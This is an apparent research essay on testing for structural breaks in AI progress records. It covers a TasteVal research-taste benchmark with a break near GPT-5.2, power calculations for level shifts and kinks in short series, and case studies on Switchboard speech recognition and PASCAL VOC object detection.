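TasteVal has eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing the training data for a small language model. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

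The compute multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a given score compared with an expert. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares their final scores, regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately poor solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models but left GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5 out of the trend because they were not at the frontier when they came out. The remaining 17 run from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 5.5 in 2026. Not all of them set a new record, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.21 on the compute multiplier, below the 0.28 of the earlier GPT-5.2.

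The scan requires at least three models on each side of a break, which leaves 12 candidate dates. The first is the release of o3 in April 2025, almost two years into the series, because only three of the models are older. Since the trimming is based on the number of models rather than on time, the scan could not have found a break in 2024 at its true date.

### The break in the compute multiplier

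Jaffe and Sherburn fitted their lines to the logarithm of the multiplier, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. F peaked at 26.5 for a break on 11 December 2025, the day GPT-5.2 was released. At most two of 3,000 resampled series without a break gave a value that large (p < 0.001). The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months from then on.

The published R-squared values provide a rough check. R-squared is the share of the variation that a model explains, so the unexplained share, 1 − R-squared, is proportional to the sum of squared residuals. One line has an R-squared of 0.82 and two lines have 0.96. The two lines use four parameters and leave 13 degrees of freedom:

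F = ((0.96 − 0.82)/2) / ((1 − 0.96)/13) = 0.070/0.0031 = 22.8

Because both R-squared values are rounded, the exact F could be anywhere from 18.8 to 27.9, a range that includes the reported 26.5.

The result does not depend on the bootstrap. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, an F of 26.5 with 2 and 13 degrees of freedom has a p-value of about 0.00003 for a single fixed date. Multiplying this by 12, to account for the search over 12 candidate dates, gives a p-value of at most about 0.0003.

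Seventeen points are enough here because the change is large compared with the scatter. The published multipliers give a sigma of about 0.4 doublings around the two lines, so a typical model lies about a third above or below its trend. In nine months, the old rate adds 0.6 doublings and the new rate adds 3. The difference of 2.4 doublings is about six sigma, not counting any jump at the break.

The variance probably differs between the two periods, though. The six earlier models scatter around their trend line with a sigma of roughly 0.2 doublings, and the eleven later ones around theirs with a sigma of roughly 0.5. The ordinary bootstrap gave misleading results under this kind of change in O'Reilly and Whelan's simulations. A wild bootstrap would therefore be a useful check on TasteVal, but it would probably still find the break. If the later releases were spread evenly over nine months,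 the new slope would be about five standard errors steeper than the old one, with the standard error calculated from each period's own scatter.

The mix of developers also changed. Anthropic made one of the six earlier models and six of the eleven later ones, and OpenAI made the rest. But growth sped up even among OpenAI's models alone. Their multiplier rose from 0.03 to 0.12, or fourfold, in the 26 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and then from 0.28 to 1.60, or almost sixfold, in less than a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra.

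Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the scan with general capability instead of time on the horizontal axis. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. F was again largest at GPT-5.2 (F = 14.5, p = 0.003), where the number of index points per doubling fell from 15.7 to 4.6. The compute multiplier also began to rise faster relative to general capability, so faster general progress does not fully account for the bend.

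### How well the break and its date survive resampling

The 3,000 series without a break show only how often such a large F would arise by chance. To test how far the result depends on the choice of eight tasks or on luck in individual runs, Jaffe and Sherburn drew 1,000 new samples of tasks, and of runs within each task, and searched for the break again in every sample.

The break fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of these samples and GPT-5.4 in another 20%. In most of the rest, it fell on Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5. The scan therefore places the change around the turn of 2026 but does not show which model it began with.

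The evidence for a break was more stable than the estimate of its date. Jaffe and Sherburn also repeated the resampling under different assumptions, including other ways of linking the models to the human baseline. At least 91% of the samples had a peak F above the 5% threshold under every change except one. When they dropped the two newest models, the share fell to 82%, which shows how much two points can affect the result in a short series.

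The sup-F test examines level and slope together, so a large value could come from a one-time jump. The doubling times indicate that the slope changed too. The 95% interval for the doubling time fell from 6.6–54 months before the break to 1.7–5.0 months after it, with no overlap. The post-break interval allows for uncertainty about the break date, and fixing the date at GPT-5.2 narrows it only slightly, to 2.3–4.8 months. A kink model gave a similar post-break doubling time of about 2.5 months.

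These estimates are more precise than the score of any single model. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Multipliers differ widely between tasks, so a different set of tasks could change a model's score a lot. But it would tend to move all models' scores in the same direction, which shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope much.

### The performance multiplier

The scan of the performance multiplier also peaked at GPT-5.2, with an F of 7.2, but the bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.12. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore kept a single trend, in which performance doubles every 14.6 months.

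Whether the break is significant depends on the threshold. The ordinary F table gives a p-value of 0.008, which would be strong evidence if someone had fixed the date beforehand. The break is also significant by Andrews's critical values, since the statistic of 7.2 is above 5.86. Only the bootstrap, which matches the length and dates of the series, puts the break well short of significance.

The test statistics also depend on how the scatter is estimated. The Chow formula uses the residuals around the two lines, but Boldea and Hall warn that this produces too many false alarms in small samples. They recommend using the residuals around the single line instead. That lowers the Wald statistic for the performance multiplier from 14.4 to about 8.9, below Andrews's threshold of 11.72. The statistic for the compute multiplier falls from 53 to about 13.7, still above the threshold.

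The test could have missed a moderate break, especially a jump, so a p-value of 0.12 does not establish that performance followed a steady trend. With an F of 7.2, fitting two lines instead of one would cut the squared error by more than half and raise R-squared from 0.83 to about 0.92. Opus 4.5, the last model before the candidate date, scored 0.37, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.70. Jaffe and Sherburn write in their abstract that the performance multiplier shows "no acceleration", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Their later statement that it shows no significant break is accurate.

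The two results are compatible because a small gain in final score can correspond to a large saving in computing time. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30. Whether the trend appears to bend therefore depends partly on which measure the researcher tests.

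## The power of the tests on a constructed record of 10 to 20 points

A break test on TasteVal's performance multiplier gave a p-value of 0.12 on 17 models. How much that result counts against a break depends on the test's power. A researcher who knows a record's dates and sigma can calculate the power against a break of any size before seeing any results.

The constructed record spans T years, divided into n equal intervals with one result in the middle of each. The errors are independent and normal with standard deviation sigma, and the trend breaks after a fraction p of the span. We first assume that the researcher knows the date of the break and whether to look for a level shift or a kink.

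### The noncentrality of a level shift

Power rises with the noncentrality, which is the square of the ratio of the true break to the standard error of its estimate. A level shift of 3 sigma, estimated with a standard error of 1.5 sigma, has a noncentrality of 4. With no break, the noncentrality is zero and the test gives false alarms 5% of the time.

If the series had no trend, a level shift of d would have a noncentrality of n·p(1−p)·(d/sigma)². The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the switch D, which is 0 before the break and 1 after it. This variance is largest when the break is in the middle of the record, with the same number of results on each side.

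A trend changes this, because the fitted line can tilt to follow part of the shift. Let u be time as a share of the span, running from 0 to 1. Then:

- the variance of D is p(1−p)
- the variance of u is 1/12
- their covariance is p(1−p)/2

The squared correlation between D and u is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances, which comes to 3p(1−p). This is the share of the shift's variation that a straight line absorbs. Only the rest counts as evidence:

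Noncentrality of a level shift = n·p(1−p)·(1 − 3p(1−p))·(d/sigma)²

When the shift is in the middle of the record, a fitted trend line accounts for three quarters of the variation in the step. For a shift of 2 sigma in 12 results, this reduces the noncentrality from 12 to 3 and the power from 88% to 34%. With 20 results, the noncentrality falls from 20 to 5, which leaves a power of 56%.

Evaluations of school programmes have the same problem. In a regression discontinuity design, pupils above a cutoff score get the programme, and the evaluator looks for a jump in outcomes at the cutoff while fitting a line through the scores. NCEE's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a US government methods report, calculates how many times as many units this design needs as random assignment does. For evenly spread scores, it needs 4.00 times as many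 with the cutoff in the middle and 2.29 times as many with a quarter of the scores on one side. The formula above, 1/(1 − 3p(1−p)), gives the same two numbers. NCEE also assumes that the slope is the same on both sides of the cutoff. In the journal version, which has the same title, Schochet (2009) concludes that evaluators typically need samples three to four times as large as under random assignment.

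### The noncentrality of a kink

For a kink, let c be the change in slope per year, so that the gap from the old trend at the end of the span is c·(1−p)·T. With time again measured from 0 to 1, the kink's regressor is 0 up to p and u − p afterwards:

- its variance is (1−p)³/3 − (1−p)⁴/4
- its covariance with u is (1−p)²·(1+2p)/12

Subtracting the part that a straight line absorbs, which is the squared covariance divided by 1/12, leaves p³(1−p)³/3. Therefore:

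Noncentrality of a kink = n·(p³(1−p)³/3)·(cT/sigma)²

The length of each segment is cubed because halving it makes the variance of the slope about eight times as large. The shorter segment has half as many results, and they span half as much time.

If the trend has a kink in the middle of the record, a single fitted line absorbs 80% of the variation the kink adds. The noncentrality is then n/48 times the square of the final gap from the old trend, measured in sigmas. For a level shift, it is n/16 times the square of the shift. A kink must therefore end about 1.7 times as far from the old trend as a level shift to be equally detectable.

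Both formulas treat the dates as a continuous spread. An exact calculation on 12 separate dates gives a noncentrality 2% lower for a level shift in the middle and 3% lower for a kink. With 20 dates, both differences are 1% or less.

Under these formulas, doubling the number of results within the same years doubles the noncentrality for either kind of break. Doubling the length of the record, with results just as frequent, also doubles it for a level shift, but multiplies it by eight for a given change in yearly slope. Extra years are therefore much more useful than extra results within the same years for testing whether progress sped up.

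### Power for a break in the middle

The table gives the power at the 5% level when the date is known and the model contains only the kind of change that occurred.

| Change in the middle of the record | 12 results | 20 results |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift of 1 sigma | 12% | 18% |
| Level shift of 2 sigma | 34% | 56% |
| Level shift of 3 sigma | 64% | 88% |
| Level shift of 4 sigma | 87% | 99% |
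| Kink, 2 sigma from the old trend by the end | 15% | 23% |
| Kink, 4 sigma from the old trend by the end | 43% | 68% |
| Kink, 6 sigma from the old trend by the end | 76% | 95% |
| Kink, 8 sigma from the old trend by the end | 94% | over 99% |

Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. To be detected that often, a level shift has to be 3.6 sigma with 12 results and 2.7 sigma with 20. A kink has to move the series 6.3 sigma from its old trend with 12 results and 4.6 sigma with 20.

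In the invented benchmark record, sigma is 0.46 points and errors fall by 2.0 points a year. A test on its 12 results would have 80% power against a jump of about 1.7 points, which is most of a year's progress. It would have the same power against a kink if the yearly fall in errors rose from 2.0 to about 2.7 points. That benchmark is unusually regular, though. If sigma were 2 points, a jump would have to be more than 7 points for the test to have 80% power.

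The Chow test has less power against either change alone, because it tests for both at once. A level shift of 2 sigma has the same noncentrality as before, but the test spreads it over two parameters and leaves one fewer degree of freedom for estimating sigma. The test's power against this shift is 23% with 12 results and 43% with 20.

### Breaks near either end

The next table shows how the power of the tests changes in a record of 20 results as a break of fixed size moves away from the middle. The two breaks are a level shift of 2.7 sigma and a slope change that would add 9.2 sigma if it lasted for the whole span. The tests have 80% power to detect each one in the middle of the record.

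| Position of the break | Level shift | Kink |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the span | 80% | 80% |
| 40% or 60% | 83% | 75% |
| 30% or 70% | 88% | 58% |
| 20% or 80% | 90% | 30% |
| 10% or 90% | 82% | 9% |

The power to detect a kink falls sharply as the break moves from the middle of the record towards either end, but the power to detect a level shift first rises slightly. Moving the shift off centre makes the numbers of points before and after it less equal, which reduces the information about its size, but also makes it easier to distinguish from a linear trend. The second effect is stronger until the break is about 21% of the way from either end. Power drops below its value in the middle only when the break is within 9% of either end.

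This resilience depends on assuming that the slope stayed the same. If the researcher has to estimate a separate slope on each side, the noncentrality of the jump is about n·p(1−p)/4·(d/sigma)². This matches the common-slope value for a break in the middle of the record, but falls steadily towards the ends. For a break at 20% of the span, power is about 60%, compared with 90% under a common slope. When only one result comes before the break, no test can distinguish a level shift from one unusual result.

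A late kink is hard to detect because few results follow it. With one result per year, for a years before the break and m years after it, the noncentrality of a kink that changes the slope by c per year is (1/3)·(a·m/(a+m))³·(c/sigma)². If the slope changes by half a sigma per year after ten steady years, a test detects the change only 8% of the time after two more years, 36% after five and 86% after ten.

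Economists had this difficulty with US productivity, which many of them now think began to grow faster around 1995. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, writes that the evidence for a break was suggestive but not statistically significant until the late 1990s. In the Canadian data, conclusions about a slowdown after 1990 changed from year to year as statisticians added new observations and revised old ones.

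A longer series does not fully solve the problem if the break stays close to either end. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* proves that the conventional tests are not consistent for a break within about √n observations of either end, which is the first or last ten in a series of 100. Their power to detect such a break need not approach 100% as the series grows.

### Uneven dates

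AI results are rarely evenly spaced in time. The table below compares four ways of placing 12 results in a 12-year record with a break in the middle. For each, it gives the smallest change that can be detected with 80% power, calculated from the exact dates.

| Dates of the results | Level shift, in sigma | Slope change, in sigma per year |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| On each side, five within two years of the break and one 5.5 years away | 2.8 | 1.1 |
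| On each side, all six between 3.5 and 5.5 years from the break | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Three before the break and nine after, evenly spaced on each side | 3.8 | 1.1 |

A long gap around the break reduces the tests' power most. A single line can pass close to two distant clusters of results whatever happened between them, so the tests can hardly distinguish a jump from steady progress. Results close to the break make a level shift much easier to find, because the trend changes little between them. Alone, they would give a poor estimate of the slopes, but adding one distant result on each side is enough to correct this.

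NCEE's figures show a milder version of the same pattern. The sample-size multiple falls from 4.00 to 2.75 when the scores follow a bell curve centered on the cutoff, and rises to 5.37 when they form two well separated clusters.

The last row suggests that a benchmark with only three results before 2012 can be tested with very little loss of power if those results cover six years and scatter as much as the later ones. ImageNet's two results before AlexNet are therefore a problem both because they are few and because they are just a year apart.

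### The cost of searching for the date

Searching for the break date, as in the sup-Wald test, raises the critical value. We can roughly estimate the loss of power by keeping the noncentrality at the true date and replacing the ordinary critical value with the one for a search. For one changing parameter, Andrews's critical value with 15% trimming is 8.68, while the ordinary F critical values are 5.12 with 12 results and 4.45 with 20.

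The table gives the smallest break in the middle of the record, in sigmas, that the tests detect with 80% power. For a kink, the size of the break is the gap from the old trend at the end of the span.

| Results | Level shift, known date | Level shift, searched | Kink, known date | Kink, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
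| 20 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

By this approximation, a break must be about 20% to 30% larger to be detected as reliably with a search as without one. The loss of power is greater for smaller breaks. Searching lowers the chance of detecting a level shift of 2 sigma from 34% to 18% with 12 results and from 56% to 28% with 20.

The approximation has errors in both directions. It understates the power because it ignores the chance that the statistic passes the threshold at a neighbouring date. But the threshold of 8.68 is a large-sample value for series without a trend, and it is probably too low for a dozen results, which would overstate the power.

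Testing each of the seven candidate dates in the invented record at one seventh of 5% keeps the overall rate of false alarms at or below 5% without relying on large samples, but it raises the threshold to about 12. The test at the true date then needs a level shift of about 5.1 sigma for 80% power, and it has only a 10% chance of detecting a shift of 2 sigma. The actual loss of power from searching across dates probably lies between the losses given by the two calculations.

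### Published simulations

El-Shagi and Giesen, at the Halle Institute for Economic Research, also measured how much power is lost when the break date is unknown, using their series of 100 observations. The coefficient of a randomly varying regressor changed exactly halfway through the series. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of 100 break sizes and searched for the break between the 16th and 85th observations.

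The magnitude of each break was chosen so that a test at the known date would just reach a given significance level, between 10% and 0.1%. Such a test would detect the break about half the time, since its statistic would fall above the threshold about as often as below. Even the best tests that were not given the date detected fewer than 40% of the breaks at the same level.

The best tests were the average and exponential versions that Andrews, Lee and Ploberger developed in *Optimal Changepoint Tests for Normal Linear Regression* (1996). The older CUSUM test, which adds up prediction errors and reports a break when the total drifts too far, did much worse. At a 10% significance level, it found even the largest breaks only about 25% of the time.

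Most simulations of very short series come from health research, which uses the term "interrupted time series" for a record with a policy change at a known date. *Sample size and power considerations for ordinary least squares interrupted time series* (Hawley, Ali and colleagues, 2019) simulated records of 6 to 50 time points, with 1,000 datasets for each scenario. The outcome was the share of patients who had a joint replacement, so the scatter depended on the number of patients at each point. Even with 12 points before the policy and 12 after, most analyses of moderate effects had too little power when each point covered few patients.

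One of their results is consistent with the level-shift formula. With 14 points on each side, detecting a one-time 34% fall from a baseline of 3.5% with 80% power required over 1,000 patients per point. With 1,000 patients, chance alone gives a sigma of about 0.53 percentage points, so the fall of 1.19 percentage points is 2.2 sigma. The formula also requires 2.2 sigma for a record of 28 points.

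The formulas explain two other findings by Hawley and colleagues. Moving the policy from the middle of the record to one third or two thirds of the way through reduced power for slope changes but made little difference for level shifts. Slope changes were also generally easier to detect than level shifts with the same average effect. A kink that averages 2 sigma over the second half of the record ends 4 sigma from the old trend, so its noncentrality is one third higher than for a steady shift of 2 sigma.

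Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated records of 10 to 100 periods, with 10,000 datasets per scenario. The baseline was 10 and the standard deviation 1, so a 10% change in level was 1 sigma. With 20 periods and an autocorrelation of 0.5 between successive errors, 80% power required a change in level of 30%, or 3 sigma. The formula gives 2.7 sigma for independent errors, and dependence lowers power.

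Linden warns against relying on studies with fewer than 20 periods and considers the estimates for 10 periods unreliable. One reason is that the required effects were up to four times as large with 10 periods as with 20. Much of that increase is expected, because 10 periods give half as many results over half as much time, and by the kink formula the required change in slope per period is then about 3.2 times as large. The other reason, which is more worrying, is that with 10 periods stronger autocorrelation generally seemed to make breaks easier to find, the reverse of the pattern in longer records. The method's corrections for dependence probably broke down on so few points.

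Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, found the same weakness when they compared several such corrections. They simulated 10,000 series for each of 800 scenarios, with 6 to 100 points per series and the break always in the middle. Most methods produced standard errors that were too small. For series of fewer than 12 points, Turner and colleagues preferred ordinary least squares with no correction.

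The scenarios are based on a review of published health studies, in which the median level shift was 1.5 sigma and the median series had 48 points. With independent errors, a test on such a series has about 72% power to detect that shift. Power would be 35% with 20 results and 21% with 12, so a test would usually miss a shift typical of health research in an AI record that short.

Rules of thumb for the minimum length of a record vary widely. Linden cites a Cochrane review group that accepts studies with three points on each side of the policy. With that few points, a level shift has to be about 7 sigma for the test to have 80% power. Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research using interrupted time*, mention a rule of 50 to 100 points in total, but object that such rules of thumb ignore the scatter and the size of the effect.

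### What a failure to reject is worth

Beard and colleagues also point out that a non-significant result from an underpowered study does not necessarily mean there was no effect. Given the power figures, such a result is only weak evidence that there was none.

Suppose a benchmark has 12 results, and someone thinks it equally likely that its level shifted by 2 sigma in a known year or that there was no break. A test fails to reject the hypothesis of no break 66% of the time if the shift occurred and 95% of the time if it did not. After a non-significant result, they should lower their probability of a shift only from 50% to 41%. If the test had 80% power, they should lower it to 17%.

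The question was even harder to settle with the ImageNet scores. If sigma is 0.22 halvings of the error rate, as it was from 2012 onwards, a test for a level shift alone has 80% power only against shifts of about 0.95 halvings or more. For a shift that large, AlexNet would have had to nearly halve the error rate on top of the existing trend, and later winners would have had to keep that lead over the trend.

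The test would have had 80% power to detect a kink only if the rate of progress had risen by about 0.76 halvings a year. The slopes of the lines fitted separately before and after 2012 differ by 0.48 halvings a year, so the test would have had less than 80% power to detect a real acceleration of that size. The Chow test's p-value of 0.38 is therefore compatible both with no change in 2012 and with a large one.

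### Why significant breaks tend to be overestimated

Low power also exaggerates the size of the breaks that reach significance. Suppose the true level shift in the middle of 12 results is 2 sigma. The noncentrality is 3, so the estimated shift has a standard error of 2/√3, or 1.15 sigma. To be significant, the estimate has to exceed 2.26 standard errors, or about 2.6 sigma.

A record whose estimate exactly matched the true shift would therefore usually fail the test. The 34% of records that pass give an average estimate of 3.1 sigma, 55% too high. On the invented benchmark, the true shift would equal about half a year of progress, and the average significant estimate would be about 0.7 years.

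Searching for the break date makes this overestimate worse. By the same approximation as before, with a threshold of 8.68, the average significant estimate is 3.4 sigma, or 70% too high. The approximation leaves out a further bias, which arises because the search tends to pick dates at which the errors make the shift look larger.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio, which is the average magnitude of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. For normally distributed estimates, the ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a problem below about 50%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives a ratio of about 2.9 at 13% power. Van Zwet and Cator prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) that the relative overestimate always shrinks as power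 rises. A stricter significance level reduces false alarms, but it also lowers power and so increases the exaggeration in the results that remain significant.

Gelman and Carlin illustrate the problem with a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter. Other research on births suggests that a real difference would be well under 1 point. With a standard error of 3.3 points, an estimate had to exceed about 6.5 points to be significant. Even if the true difference were a full point, significant estimates would exaggerate its size eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

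"Beyond Power Calculations" (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) recommends calculating power from an effect size that outside evidence makes plausible, not from the study's own estimate. If power is calculated from the estimated size of a significant break, the test can appear to have had plenty of power to find it. For an AI benchmark, the outside evidence could be the changes on similar benchmarks, if researchers did not select those benchmarks for their striking breaks.

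The exaggeration comes from selecting significant estimates, not from the fitting method. When Turner and colleagues averaged the estimates from all their simulated series, significant or not, every method gave about the right level shift and slope change. Someone who wants to know how much progress changed across many benchmarks should therefore average the estimates from all of them, because an average of only the significant breaks would be too high.

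## Speech recognition and object detection records that cross 2012

ImageNet had only two results before AlexNet, so a better test for a break in 2012 needs a benchmark with a longer history. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* suggests object detection and speech recognition. It plots object detection accuracy, which began to rise in 2012 or 2013 after "years of nothing", and says that speech and image recognition followed.

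### Fifteen results on Switchboard

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which American strangers discuss an assigned topic. A program transcribes the calls, and its word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The US standards institute NIST ran regular contests on such calls, and the Switchboard part of its 2000 test set later became the usual benchmark.

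| Date | Team | Word error (%) | Log (base 2) of error | Deep network | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | First published test | 78 | 6.29 | No | Other |
| 1995 | IBM | 43 | 5.43 | No | Other |
| Mar 2000 | Cambridge | 19.3 | 4.27 | No | 2000 |
| Apr 2002 | Cambridge | 16.4 | 4.04 | No | 2000 |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2 | 3.93 | No | Other |
| Aug 2011 | Microsoft | 16.1 | 4.01 | Yes | 2000 |
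| Dec 2011 | Microsoft | 15.5 | 3.95 | Yes | 2000 |
| Aug 2013 | Brno | 12.6 | 3.66 | Yes | 2000 |
| May 2014 | IBM | 10.4 | 3.38 | Yes | 2000 |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0 | 3.00 | Yes | 2000 |
| Apr 2016 | IBM | 6.6 | 2.72 | Yes | 2000 |
| Sep 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2 | 2.63 | Yes | 2000 |
| Oct 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8 | 2.54 | Yes | 2000 |
| Mar 2017 | IBM | 5.5 | 2.46 | Yes | 2000 |
| Aug 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1 | 2.35 | Yes | 2000 |

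The 78% and the 16.4% come from *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003), and the 19.3% comes from the same group's *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*. The figures for 1995, 2004 and 2013 to 2015 come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). Both 2011 figures come from *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011). The first is for a network the group had presented that August in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*.

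IBM's 6.6% appears in the slides of Saon (2017), *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and its 5.5% appears in Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Microsoft reported its last three records in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016, revised in 2017) and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*.

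A chart in Saon's slides joins results from 1993 to 2017 into one curve, with a footnote that the points for 1993, 1995 and 2004 use other test sets. Changing the test set can affect the error rate more than years of research. Cambridge's March 2000 system had an error rate of 19.3% on the Switchboard calls in the 2000 test and 32.5% on those in the 1998 test. A chart that switched from the 1998 test to the 2000 test would show a 41% fall in error with no change in the system.

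These results therefore do not form one consistent series. Twelve of them share a test set, but only two of the twelve precede deep networks. A series that mixes test sets has five results from before deep networks, but it includes three other test sets. It also excludes both 2011 results, because IBM's 15.2% from 2004 is lower than either. The first deep-learning record in the mixed series dates from August 2013.

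### The Chow test at three dates

A single line fitted to the logs of the twelve results on the 2000 test is 4.57 − 0.103·t, where t is the number of years since January 2000. Its squared residuals sum to 1.704. With separate lines before and after a break between December 2011 and August 2013, the squared residuals sum to 0.030. The Chow formula gives F = (1.673/2)/(0.030/8), or about 220, compared with a 5% critical value of 4.46.

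| Second line starts with | Results before and after | F, log error | F, raw error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2011 | 2 and 10 | 176 | 142 |
| Aug 2013 | 4 and 8 | 220 | 50 |
| May 2014 | 5 and 7 | 89 | 29 |

Unlike the tests on ImageNet, every test here rejects a single line by a wide margin. Of the three dates, a break after December 2011 fits best on log error, and one in August 2011 fits best on raw error. No record falls between January 2012 and January 2013, so both dates split the results the same way and the test cannot distinguish them.

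The two earlier dates imply very different histories. If the break is in August 2011, the trend line before it runs through Cambridge's two results, with error falling by 7.5% a year. Extended to August 2011, that line predicts an error rate of 8.0%, half that of Microsoft's first deep network. IBM reached 8.0% in May 2015. Deep learning therefore began far behind the old trend, and part of the large F statistic comes from the nine years without a record rather than from a leap in 2011.

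With the break after December 2011, the old line includes the first two deep networks and is almost flat, at 1.3% a year. The new line starts below it and falls by 20% a year. Moving those two results across the break changes the pattern from a setback followed by faster progress to stagnation followed by a jump and faster progress.

The speech recognition record shows no jump like AlexNet's in 2011, although the change of method was just as large. Seide and colleagues trained an older system and a deep network on the same 309 hours of speech, and the deep network had an error rate of 16.1%, 32% lower than the older system's 23.6%. The record fell by only 2%, because Cambridge had already reached 16.4% with the older method by combining several systems and adapting them to each speaker. A record series compares the best systems of each period, and a new method may at first do no better than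 an old one that teams have refined for years.

### How the first year changes the answer

The next table uses log error and, except in the last row, a break just before August 2013. The t statistic tests only the change in slope and must exceed about 2.3 (2.45 in the last row) to be significant at the 5% level.

| Series | Results | Yearly fall in error before | Yearly fall after | F | t for the slope change |
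|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 test only | 12 | 1.3% | 20.1% | 220 | 17.7 |
| Mixed tests, from 1993 | 13 | 13.9% | 20.1% | 21 | 2.1 |
| Mixed tests, from 1995 | 12 | 11.3% | 20.1% | 30 | 4.2 |
| Mixed tests, from 2000 | 11 | 5.4% | 20.1% | 214 | 13.8 |
| From 2000, with the 2004 result converted | 10 | 12.6% | 19.3% | 59 | 3.7 |

Starting the record in 1993 instead of 2000 more than doubles the estimated rate of progress before the break and makes the slope change narrowly insignificant. That result assumes equal scatter before and after the break, but sigma is about 0.30 halvings before it and 0.04 after. If the test allows the scatter to differ, the slope change is just significant at the 5% level.

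F remains large in the series from 1993 because of the change in level. The line through the first five results predicts an error rate of 3.2% for August 2013, but the record was 12.6%. The break is mostly a result of the field falling far behind its 1990s pace, so someone who read only the F statistic might wrongly credit it to deep learning.

Using raw error changes even the direction of the result. In the series from 1993, the break is highly significant (F = 10.1), but progress slowed, with error falling by 5.3 points a year before the break and 1.8 points a year after it.

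The last row uses IBM's 15.2% error rate on the 2004 test to estimate its error rate on the 2000 test. Saon and colleagues scored one network on several test sets in 2017, and its error rate was 7.2% on the 2000 test and 10.1% on the 2004 test. Applying the same ratio to IBM's result gives 10.8% on the 2000 test, which no deep network beat until May 2014, so the break in this row falls just before that month. But the ratio comes from a network built 13 years later, and it may have been different for the older system.

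Comparisons within a single test set are safer, though they cover less time. Cambridge cut its error on the whole 1998 test from 39.5% to 35.0% between September 1998 and March 2000, a fall of 7.7% a year. Its two results on the 2000 test give a similar rate of 7.5% a year, but the later result, 16.4%, understates the system's error because the group had used the 2000 calls to develop that system, in 2002. Its error on new calls from the same collection was 19.8%.

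The most credible reading of these data is that the rate was at most 8% a year before deep learning and nearly 20% after it. That reading rests on one laboratory's work over less than four years, and the later systems were also trained on about seven times as much transcribed speech.

### Object detection on PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC tests whether a program can find every object of 20 kinds in a photograph and draw a box around each. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The organisers issued new test photographs in most years, so the yearly winning scores do not form a record series on a fixed benchmark.

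Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) introduced R-CNN in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. R-CNN cuts about 2,000 candidate regions from each photograph and feeds them through a deep network. The team compared it with older detectors on test sets from several years. The scores below are from a later revision of the paper.

| Test set | Best older detector in the comparison | R-CNN |
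|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 34.3% | 58.5% |
| VOC 2010 | 40.4% | 53.7% |
| VOC 2012 | At most 41.0% | 53.3% |

The gain ranges from about 12 to 24 points, mainly because the comparison on the 2007 photographs includes only one family of older detectors. R-CNN also scored 5 points higher on those photographs than on the later ones. Girshick and colleagues had used the 2007 photographs to choose R-CNN's design, so the 2007 figure is the least trustworthy of the three.

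A Chow test needs several dated results on one test set. On VOC 2007, the comparison includes two older detectors from the same family, which score 33.7% and 34.3%, and two versions of R-CNN, which score 58.5% and 66.0%. Fitting a separate line to each pair leaves no degrees of freedom, so the F statistic is undefined. The jump is obvious without a test, but four points are too few to show whether the yearly rate of progress also changed.

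Girshick and colleagues write that progress was slow from 2010 to 2012, when teams made small gains by combining systems and varying successful methods. The break came in late 2013, two years after Microsoft's first result on Switchboard, with one successful way of using deep networks. Using deep networks was not enough by itself, since another network-based detector from the same period scored 30.5% on VOC 2007, below the older methods. A record series would omit that result.

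### Why record series violate the test's assumptions

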